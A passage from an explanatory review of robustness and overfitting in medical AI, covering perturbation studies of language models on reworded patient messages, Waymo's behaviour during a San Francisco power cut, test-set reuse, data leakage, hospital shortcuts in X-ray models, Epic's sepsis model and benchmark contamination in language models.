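|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 79.6% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 70.7% | 65.7% | 66.8% |
| InternVL-3-9B | 75.7% | 64.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% | 60.7% | 66.8% |
| Lingshu-7B | 78.6% | 77.1% | 69.3% |

The models' accuracies on the original data were within 9 points of each other, but damaging the data lowered them by anywhere from about 1 point to 16. InternVL did better than GPT-4o-Mini on clean data and worse on both kinds of damaged data. Lingshu, a medical model, had seen data from the same collection in training, which may explain why the streaks lowered its accuracy so little. All five models did worse when they had to answer in their own words, but Xu and colleagues scored those answers by their overlap with a reference text, so a correct answer in different words would also have scored lower.

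### Testing models on free text

Damage is easier to see in a blurred scan than in a patient's message, which has no clean original to compare it with. Patients differ in how they write, and no list of fields defines what a normal message contains. It is therefore hard to estimate P(X) for text, or to say whether a given message is unfamiliar to a model that learned from much of the internet.

A perturbation test avoids the problem by changing an input in a way that should not alter the right answer and checking whether the prediction changes. Under the four-part definition of robustness, the domain is a set of rewordings. The test does not require known answers if the question is yes-or-no, since two different replies to the same case cannot both be right. However, someone has to judge that the new wording leaves the medical case unchanged, and the test is only valid if that judgment is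 correct.

A stress test is any evaluation designed to probe behaviour that the held-out test does not measure, and a perturbation test is one kind. Some of the stress tests below also change the information available to a model or the answers it may give, so a drop in accuracy on those tests means something different.

### Physicians and models on the same reworded cases

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), the most informative study so far, tested both language models and physicians on reworded cases. Including physicians helps show whether a rewording confuses models in particular or confuses everyone.

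The team started from 1,954 cases in four collections. These were posts from a Reddit forum where patients ask doctors for advice, messages from cancer patients with summaries of their records, short cases for testing clinical judgement, and exam-style descriptions. GPT-4o then rewrote the cases in up to four ways:

- It swapped the patient's gender.
- It removed all signs of gender.
- It made the patient's tone more colourful, with words such as "really" and "very".
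- It made the patient sound less certain, with words such as "maybe" and "I think".

The team first removed cases in which gender mattered medically, such as pregnancy or prostate cancer. It changed the tone only in the forum posts and the cancer patients' messages, since the other collections don't include patients' own words. The original and altered versions totaled 6,232 scenarios.

Each scenario had three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience answered for 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians answered for each scenario, and none saw two versions of the same case. The team treated the physicians' majority answer on the original version as correct for all versions. Five models answered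 every scenario three times with different random seeds, and the team used the majority answer from the three runs.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the three questions. For changes in tone, it compares each rater's answers on reworded messages with that rater's answers on the originals from the same two collections.

| Rater | Accuracy on original cases | Change after gender rewrites (points) | Change under colourful tone (points) |
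|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | −2 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3 | −10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −10 | −16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −2 | −5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −15 | −13 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −3 | −4 |

GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the physicians on the original cases, and Qwen and Llama scored within a point of them. A hospital choosing a model by these scores would see little difference between the three, but adding a few intensifiers to the cases separated them by more than 10 points.

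Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive than physicians to how a patient writes. This is clearly true of GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek, but Llama's accuracy fell about as much as the physicians' did. MedGemma's small drop is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the model got about a quarter of the original cases wrong and so had fewer correct answers to lose.

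The physicians' own 5-point loss may partly reflect how they were scored. On the original cases, each physician was one of the three whose majority set the correct answer, which raises the physicians' score there. They had no such advantage on the reworded cases. They may therefore be less sensitive to tone than they appear, and the true gap between them and GPT-4o may be wider than 5 points.

Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. But rewording could also lead models to recommend too little care. One cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing and asked whether this was a side effect of treatment. In the uncertain version, the patient had "some difficulty swallowing" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. The physicians wanted to see and test the patient in both versions.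 Four of the five models, including GPT-4o, recommended both for the original message but neither for the reworded one.

### Did the rewriting change the case?

Tone may carry medical information. A patient who calls a pain "really" bad may be in more pain, and one who is unsure whether lunch was spicy gives the doctor less information. A model that changes its answer in response to tone may therefore be right to do so. The physicians' answers lend this some support, since their majority answer also changed for roughly 9% to 27% of the tone rewrites, depending on the question and the tone.

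To meet the objection, the team repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewriting, accuracy changed as follows:

| Rater | Change on cases where physicians kept their answer (points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

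The effect persists when the cases that also affected the physicians are excluded, but it shrinks considerably for GPT-4o under a colourful tone. On the remaining cases, its accuracy fell by 3.0 points for managing at home, 8.1 for seeing a clinician and 5.2 for tests and referrals. The average drop is a little over 5 points, compared with 10 on all cases, so about half of GPT-4o's loss under a colourful tone seems to come from cases that also affected the physicians. Qwen and DeepSeek lost nearly as much accuracy as they did on all cases.

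The comparison with physicians is weaker than it looks in the table. The team selected cases in which the physicians had been stable, so the physicians were bound to look stable. If it had selected cases in which GPT-4o kept its answer, GPT-4o would have looked stable and the physicians might not have. A fairer check would show each version to two panels of physicians, use one panel's answers to choose the cases, and score only the other panel.

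The restricted analysis shows that models changed their answers on rewrites for which most physicians still gave the original answer. Chance is unlikely to explain much of this, because each model's answer was the majority of three runs, with settings that left little or no randomness. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that an unchanged yes-or-no answer does not prove that two texts are medically equivalent, since a physician might recommend a visit in both cases but want one sooner. The rewrites also came from GPT-4o rather than from patients, and real patients who write colourfully may differ in other ways.

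### When people are the less stable ones

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a kind of change that affected people more than models. The study collected 800 texts and asked the same three questions about each. The human raters were 36 medical students, with three rating each text, and the models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med.

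For 100 of the exam-style cases, two copies of GPT-4 acted out a conversation between doctor and patient, and GPT-4 then summarised what the patient had said. After reading the summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often than after reading the original descriptions, and tests and referrals about 20% less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. The conversations may have left out worrying details. If so, the students were right to change their recommendations, and the models' stability was not a strength.

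For changes of gender and tone, the study reports that the models were less stable than the students. Its measure was mutual information, which is how much the answer to one version reveals about the answer to the other:

MI = Σ P(a, b) ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the rewrite, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. The students had higher values in nearly every comparison.

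Mutual information is a flawed measure of stability. A model that told every patient to see a doctor would never change its answer, but its mutual information would be zero because a constant answer carries no information. The models in the study came close to this on some questions, almost never recommending managing at home and almost always recommending tests. Low mutual information may therefore reflect one-sided answers as much as unstable ones. The 2026 study is better evidence that tone affects models because it compares accuracy before and after a rewrite, which avoids this problem.

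### Patients who forget, ramble or withhold

Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, built a simulated patient that language models had to interview before naming a diagnosis. The 300 cases came from a synthetic collection and from emergency department records. Llama-3.1-70B played each patient with two of these traits: forgetfulness, anxiety, rambling, poor knowledge of health, reluctance to admit things such as drinking, and belief in something read online.

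A language model told to play a confused patient may invent symptoms, so a checking program compared each reply with the patient's record and sent back any that contradicted it. This cut the rate of invented facts from 24% to 7%.

Seven open-weight models played the doctor, and all were much less accurate with difficult patients than with patients who answered clearly. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 69.2% for Qwen-2.5-72B, the best of them, and from 58.0% to 33.5% for Mistral-7B. Conversations with difficult patients were 34% to 55% longer. Extra training on medical texts reduced the drop in accuracy only slightly, to 22.4 percentage points for BioMistral-7B from 24.5 for the ordinary Mistral-7B.

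These losses are larger than GPT-4o's under a colourful tone, but they do not measure sensitivity to wording, because a patient who hides a symptom withholds information. Even the best possible doctor would be wrong more often. VeriSim has no human doctors interviewing the same simulated patients, so it is unknown how much of the 15 to 25 point loss a good clinician would have avoided.

In 44% of the failures, an irrelevant remark misled the model. For example, when one simulated patient with pneumonia talked about a family trip, the model might pursue infections that travellers catch. In another 38%, the model did not ask what a vague phrase such as "sugar problems" meant. A doctor can avoid both mistakes without knowing anything the patient withheld. Mansouri and colleagues attribute the remaining 18% to premature diagnoses.

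### When none of the answers fits

An input can also be unfamiliar because the right answer is not among the options. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, on three collections of multiple-choice medical questions. They kept each case description the same and changed the options.

The main experiment replaced the correct answer with "None of the above", alongside three wrong answers. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. Otherwise, the models picked a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5.2 chose the replacement in 25% of cases when it was "I don't know" and in 20% when it was "I need assistance".

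The three phrases served the same purpose, since each was the only way to avoid a wrong diagnosis, but they differ slightly in meaning. If a model has ruled out all three diagnoses, "I don't know" is arguably false. That may explain part of the drop from 50% to 25%, but not why GPT-5.2 so often gave a wrong diagnosis instead of either phrase.

Guo and colleagues then offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know" as options. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. On this evidence, a hospital cannot safely rely on the models tested to flag unfamiliar cases, even when they have a way to do so. Most of the reported results come from prompts that required an immediate answer. Asking the models to reason first increased how often they rejected all the diagnoses by 2 to 9 points on average.

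### A system that mostly ignored rewording

Sensitivity to wording can be avoided. Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, built a system that searches a table of 159 cancer trial records. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, turns the clinician's question into a database query, and the database selects the trials.

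Researchers altered medical questions by putting them in lower case, using brand names for drugs, abbreviating diseases and using shorthand for drug classes. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference changed by between −0.3 and +1.3 percentage points. Typing errors in a medical term lowered that share by 5.9 points.

The system compares names in the question with names in the table before it runs a query, but this step may not explain its stability. When Roy Choudhury and colleagues removed it in a separate test of 300 questions, accuracy did not measurably change. The task itself may matter more. A question about which bladder cancer trials enrolled over 500 patients has the same definite meaning however one phrases it, whereas tone can influence advice on whether to stay at home. The system was also less accurate than it was stable, matching the reference exactly on only 59%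 of the 1,500 standard questions.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

Most of the models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. The triage study's best model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and the strongest model in any of the studies, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025. None of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so the losses they found can't be generalized to all language models.

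Some newer and larger models were more robust. GPT-5-Mini's performance fell less than GPT-4o-Mini's with both streaked scans and typing errors, and GPT-5.2 rejected a set of wrong diagnoses more often than GPT-4o. In VeriSim, performance fell less for models with 70 billion parameters or more than for the small ones. But models that performed better on ordinary inputs were not reliably more stable. In the triage study, Qwen and Llama had nearly the same accuracy on the original cases but very different losses when the cases were altered. In CLEAR, the gap between finding a right answer and rejecting wrong ones tended to widen as models grew. A hospital considering a newer model would therefore have to repeat the perturbation test, which takes relatively little work once it has the reworded cases.

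### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Driverless cars can also face unfamiliar inputs when traffic lights fail. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Some driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped at junctions and stayed there, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

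Waymo's designers had anticipated dark traffic lights. According to an account the company published a few days later, its software treats them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. In some cases, however, a car sends staff a request to confirm its interpretation of the situation. So many cars sent requests at once that a queue formed, and cars waited in the road for replies.

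In the terms used for patient records, this looks like covariate shift. A dark traffic light still meant the same thing, and the software could usually handle one. But dark lights went from rare to common within minutes, and the company had planned its human backup for the old frequency. Testing the software on one dark junction at a time would have missed the problem, because the delay arose from many cars needing help at once.

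Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It also said it would revise its rules for when a car requests confirmation and change its emergency procedures. If cars request confirmation less often, they will wait less in the next power cut, but people will have fewer chances to catch mistakes.

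## Overfitting to controlled data and how designers guard against it

Developers of predictive models overfit to controlled data when they rely on something that is true of their development data but not of the world. The data are controlled because the developers chose their source, cleaned them and fixed them before testing. Waymo made a similar mistake when it planned its human backup around how often traffic lights usually fail.

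People use the word "overfitting" for at least four problems:

- **Fitting noise:** the model learns accidents of its training sample.
- **Test-set reuse:** developers try many models on one test set and keep the highest scorer, which was partly lucky.
- **Leakage:** information reaches the model in training or testing that it would not have in real use.
- **Shortcuts:** the model relies on marks of the place where people collected the data, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray.

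A held-out test exposes fitting noise. The other three can all survive it and leave developers with a score that is too high.

### Fitting noise

Large models can memorise their training records, including accidental details. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used a neural network with almost 7 million parameters to read chest X-rays. They note that it would have overfitted if trained indefinitely, so they checked it on separate data throughout training and stopped when its performance there stopped improving. The penalties for complexity in Bousquet and Elisseeff's theory are also meant to prevent overfitting.

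### The best of 1,000 coin flippers

Suppose 1,000 programs each predict a yes-or-no outcome by flipping a coin, and a developer scores them all on the same 1,000 cases. Each program's expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158, or 1.6 percentage points.

If 1,000 programs each guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no cases, each has slightly under a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 550 or more right, so about one should do so. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best scorer will therefore appear about 55% accurate (50 + 3.24 × 1.58 = 55.1), but it will be right half the time on new cases.

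More generally, the expected score of the best of k coin flippers on n cases is at most

0.5 + √(ln k / 2n).

This limit is 55.9% for 1,000 programs and 1,000 test cases. It rises only to 58.3% if the number of programs grows to a million, and falls to 51.9% if there are still 1,000 programs but 10,000 test cases. Reusing a test set is therefore mainly a risk when the set is small.

The problem gets worse if the developer uses the scores to build the next model. Suppose the developer keeps only the programs that scored above 50% and combines them by majority vote. Each of the roughly 490 remaining programs is right on about 51.3% of the test cases, and the vote adds up their small advantages. The combined program scores about 71% on the test set but still 50% on new cases.

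### A new test set for ImageNet

Researchers had compared image models on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, so many expected that reuse had inflated the scores. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* The photographs came from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and paid online workers selected them using nearly the same instructions.

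Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points. To find the reason, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error rates into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

Here L_S and L_S′ are a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ are its error rates on the unlimited supplies of images the two sets were drawn from. The first part is the effect of reusing the old test set, the second is the difference between the two sources, and the third is chance variation in drawing the new images. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about 1 percentage point.

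To separate the other two, they compared models of different ages. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old images, so if reuse were to blame, they should lose more on the new ones. But accuracy closely followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model with 60% accuracy on the old test gets 46.4% on the new one, and a model with 80% gets 68.6%, so a 20-point improvement on the old test corresponds to about 22 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, each point gained on the old test corresponds to 1.69 points on the new one. In both cases, the ranking of models is nearly the same on the old and new tests.

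Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder. They made two further versions of the new test set from the same pool. On the version with the images that workers had most often matched to the category, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. On their main version, chosen to resemble the original, it was 12 points lower. However, workers selected the images in the main version about as often as the original ones (73% against 71%), so this measure of difficulty can't explain the whole drop. A 12-point loss from rebuilding a test set is rather worrying, since nobody had changed the task or damaged the pictures.

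The result does not completely rule out inflated scores from test-set reuse, because the line would look the same if reuse raised every model's score by the same amount. The result also comes from two large image collections. A hospital that compares 1,000 candidate models on 500 patients is closer to the coin-flipping example. If all the models guessed at random, the best would score about 57%.

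### Leakage

Suppose a team has records of 200 patients, half of whom deteriorated, with 10,000 yes-or-no measurements per patient that are pure noise. The team picks the measurement that best matches the outcome across all 200 patients, then divides the patients into training and test sets. That measurement will match the outcome for about 64% of patients in both sets, so a model that uses it will pass the held-out test even though it predicts new patients no better than chance. If the team had divided the patients first and picked the measurement using only the training set, the model would have scored about 50% on the test set.

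Teams also leak information when they fill in missing values using training and test records together, leave copies of the same record in both sets, or train on events that happened after those they test on. An input can also be a proxy for the outcome if it records something people do only once they know the outcome.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered reviews in which researchers had found such errors in their own fields, and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest version of their list, published in May 2024 on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, has 648 papers in 30 fields. In an update, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they call the total a vast underestimate, since errors turn up mostly where someone has looked.

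The total of 648 papers combines several problems, and 156 of the papers come from a single review of legal research. Some papers had no separate test data, so they had no protection even against fitting noise. Others had test data from the wrong population, which is closer to distribution shift. The list can't be used to estimate how common these problems are across science, because it includes only reviews that found problems.

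Leakage can reverse a paper's conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran the analyses from four papers that reported that complex models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression. One paper used inputs that stood in for the outcome, and the other three filled in missing values in ways that mixed training and test data. After the errors were corrected, the complex models were not substantively better in any of the four. The errors were in the code and data, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

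### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues is the clearest case of a shortcut. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays counted as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

In the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the cases without pneumonia came from NIH. A program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore gets an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on their combined test data, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 within NIH, and 0.815 in Indiana.

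The network was not given the hospital as an input, but the hospital could be identified from the images. A second network, trained to identify the source, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped, though most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish images from inpatient wards and the emergency department every time. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only after the network had separated the two groups of images.

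To check that the network exploited these differences, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
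| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on the home test and generally worse in Indiana. A developer with only the home test would have picked the first row, which has the worst Indiana result. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the home results are hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

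Models that read tissue slides also pick up on which medical centre a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large models that turn slides into numbers for other programs to use. In all but one, the numbers clustered more by medical centre than by cancer type. A later evaluation, *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), measured each sample separately and found that even models that did well on average had some samples where the centre mattered more than the biology.

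### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health record software to hospitals, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

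Part of the difference comes from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model thus learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discounted warnings that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a senior member of the team, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value.

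The model also took antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the input partly contains their diagnosis. This is leakage if the model is meant to warn them earlier. The published figures do not show how much of the drop came from leakage, how much from the definition and how much from differences between hospitals.

Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

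Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, and it beat the old version in every system. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits, better than in most earlier studies, which suggests that these figures depend heavily on the patients and on how sepsis is defined.

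The new version still has practical problems. When hospitals set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. In Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 when each visit was counted once but 0.72 when every 15-minute score was counted separately. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original model.

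### Test questions in language models' training data

Developers train large language models on much of the internet, which includes the questions people use to test them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this leakage, usually called contamination, can happen. Developers may collect the test files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. They may add similar questions in later stages of training, and some may include test questions on purpose.

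*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides unusually direct evidence that test questions have leaked into models' training data. The paper tested four publicly available models by giving each a few solved examples and one test question, then letting it keep writing after the answer. Some continued with other questions from the same test, in order, with the correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it along with the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA, and copied a spelling mistake in one problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

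The researchers then recalculated scores on 20 tests, counting every answer to a leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

This adjustment is harsh because it gives no credit for leaked questions, even though the model may be able to solve some of them without having memorised them. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's adjusted score of 14.2 comes from the 14.6% of questions with no detected leak, so it answered about 97% of those correctly. The same calculation for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, gives 86%, compared with 91% for the whole test. Either memorising added little to these scores or the strict matching missed many leaks, and the leaked questions alone aren't enough to determine which.

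Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' answers to original test questions and to paraphrases. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. Across 47 public models and 3,691 questions, the model rankings on the two versions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When they added models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test, one of them fell 17 places.

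These results are compatible. If every model's training data contain a similar amount of a test, all the scores rise and the order stays the same. The order changes when one developer's data contain far more of the test than another's, as seems to be the case with ERNIE. Most of the models in Xiao and Cheng's study belong to older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* covers only four models, so it is unclear how common uneven leaks are now. In either case, the inflated scores are a problem for a hospital that wants to know how often a model will be right, and not just which model is best.

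Test material also leaks into the training data of commercial models. In early 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing software bugs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken.

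### Holding out whole sites and later periods

Designers can make the held-out test harder by keeping back entire hospitals instead of randomly chosen patients. Details specific to the training hospitals, such as their scanners or paperwork, then cannot raise the model's test score. Splitting by hospital also prevents leakage through patients whose records would otherwise appear in both training and test data. With several hospitals, a team can repeat the procedure, leaving out a different one each time.

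The result of testing on a held-out site depends heavily on which site the team chooses. Zech and colleagues' NIH model had an AUC of 0.750 on NIH data, 0.725 on Indiana data and 0.695 on Mount Sinai data. The drop in Indiana could have been due to chance, so a team that had held out only Indiana would probably have concluded that the model generalized well.

Some shortcuts exist at every site. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is visible on an X-ray. A model that relies on the tube to detect collapsed lungs will do well at any hospital where most of the cases in the data have already been treated. In an emergency department, where patients don't have the tube yet, it may miss the collapsed lung.

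Holding out a later period, as the CHARTwatch team did, works similarly. It prevents a model from learning from the future and gives some idea of how performance changes over time. It can't reveal changes that happen after the test period, such as a new laboratory test introduced the following year.

### Locked and reusable test sets

The simplest guard against test-set reuse is to withhold the test set until the developers have made all their choices using validation data. This takes discipline, because a team whose model fails will want to improve it and test again.

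Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a method designed for machine learning competitions, allows repeated tests but limits what developers learn from them. It reports a new score only when a model beats the previous best by more than a set margin. If the margin is 6 points and the starting score is 50%, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 coin flippers would register an improvement is about 6%. The voting trick fails too, because the developer never finds out which programs scored slightly above 50%. The drawback is that a real improvement of 3 points also goes unreported.

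Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may have followed something like the Ladder without intending to, because they mostly build on models that clearly beat the previous best. That might explain why years of reusing ImageNet did so little visible harm. They also suggest that the models were so similar that choosing the best-scoring ones gained little from chance. Their data do not support one explanation over the other.

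Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a more general method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The developer can access the test set only through a program. When the developer requests a score, the program compares the model's scores on the training and test sets. If they are close, it returns the training score, which reveals nothing new about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added. Each noisy test score uses up part of a fixed budget, and the guarantees against overfitting no longer hold once the budget runs out.

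All of these methods protect the test set from the developer's choices, but they do nothing about shortcuts, because a locked test set from the same hospital contains the same metal tokens. They also depend on the questions staying secret. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even tests with restricted access can end up in training data through copies and the outputs of other models.

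### Leakage audits

In an audit for leakage, reviewers check whether each input in the pipeline would be available to the model at the moment of prediction. They also check that the team split the data before computing any averages or limits or making any selections. For Epic's first model, checking when inputs became available would have drawn attention to antibiotics.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form, the model info sheet, in which researchers must argue that each type of leakage is absent. They say it would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers, but this test favours the form because they already knew the errors. A researcher who misunderstands the data can give wrong answers in good faith, and an outsider can verify the answers only by re-running the analysis with the original code and data.

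Outsiders usually can't inspect a language model's training data, so they have to infer leakage from its behaviour. Xiao and Cheng tried their paraphrase comparison on models with known leaks. It flagged 62% to 75% of those trained on the original test questions and neither of the two trained only on legitimate data. But it missed all eight models trained on the paraphrases, because they did no better on the original wording. Adding a third set of newly written questions exposed that group. The continuation method in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* can also miss leaks, because a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it. So although a high rate of exact copies is strong evidence of a leak, a rate of zero is only weak evidence of clean data.

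Small changes to a test can also help detect overfitting. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two coding models lost 13 and 16 points when researchers altered the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks. The models could have memorised solutions, or the changes could have made the tasks harder.

### Outside validation

In external validation, people who did not build the model test it on their own data. This can reveal all four problems at once, because the new data was not used for training or tuning and is unaffected by mistakes in the original data. The testers also choose their own definition of the outcome, which mattered a great deal for Epic's sepsis model, and they have less reason to hope for a good result.

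Developers' own figures are often optimistic. Patel and colleagues found 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering over 2.3 million patients. Three of the models, for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care, performed below the range Epic had reported. The deterioration index did not; its AUC was 0.79, compared with Epic's 0.80.

However, a model's performance at one outside hospital is a poor guide to its performance at another. For every Epic model with more than one study, results varied between sites by far more than chance would explain. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the newer sepsis model, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. At a threshold of 37, the first system would have caught far fewer cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital test the model locally.

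Outside validation also comes late. Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's first sepsis model when the Michigan results appeared. A poor result doesn't identify the cause, so developers still need an audit or an experiment like Zech and colleagues' to find out what to fix.

### Varied data and augmentation

Designers can also try to stop a model from learning misleading patterns. More training data makes it harder to fit noise, since chance patterns tend to cancel out. Data from more hospitals makes any one hospital's marks less useful for prediction.

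The pneumonia experiment shows that variety alone isn't enough. When data from two hospitals were combined, the network could improve its predictions by recognising the hospital, because one had far more pneumonia than the other. Performance held up in Indiana only when both hospitals had the same share of cases. A team that pools data should check how the outcome is distributed across sites and, if necessary, sample the records to balance it. This means discarding data, and it works only for differences the team knows about.

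*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a comparison of 20 tissue-slide models in which those with more training data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69. The models still lost accuracy when they moved between centres, despite attempts to standardise the slides' colours and remove each centre's signature from the models' output.

Augmentation means adding altered copies of training examples with known labels. A developer might rotate an image, change its brightness or paste in a different background, so that the model learns to ignore these changes. *RoentMod* went further and used a generative model to make modified copies of real chest X-rays. Training on both the originals and the copies improved the AUC for several conditions, by 3% to 19% on two of the collections. On outside data, though, models trained on many more real X-rays did better.

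Augmentation protects against the variations that designers think of. Zech and colleagues found the inverted colours only when they looked through the images by hand, so they couldn't have added inverted copies beforehand. Augmentation can also teach a model to ignore something that matters. If brightness helps to distinguish fluid from air in a lung, training a model to disregard brightness will make it less accurate.

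### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can neglect a small group at little cost. Suppose that 95% of patients are in group A and 5% in group B, and a team has two candidate models:

| | Error rate in group A | Error rate in group B | Average error rate |
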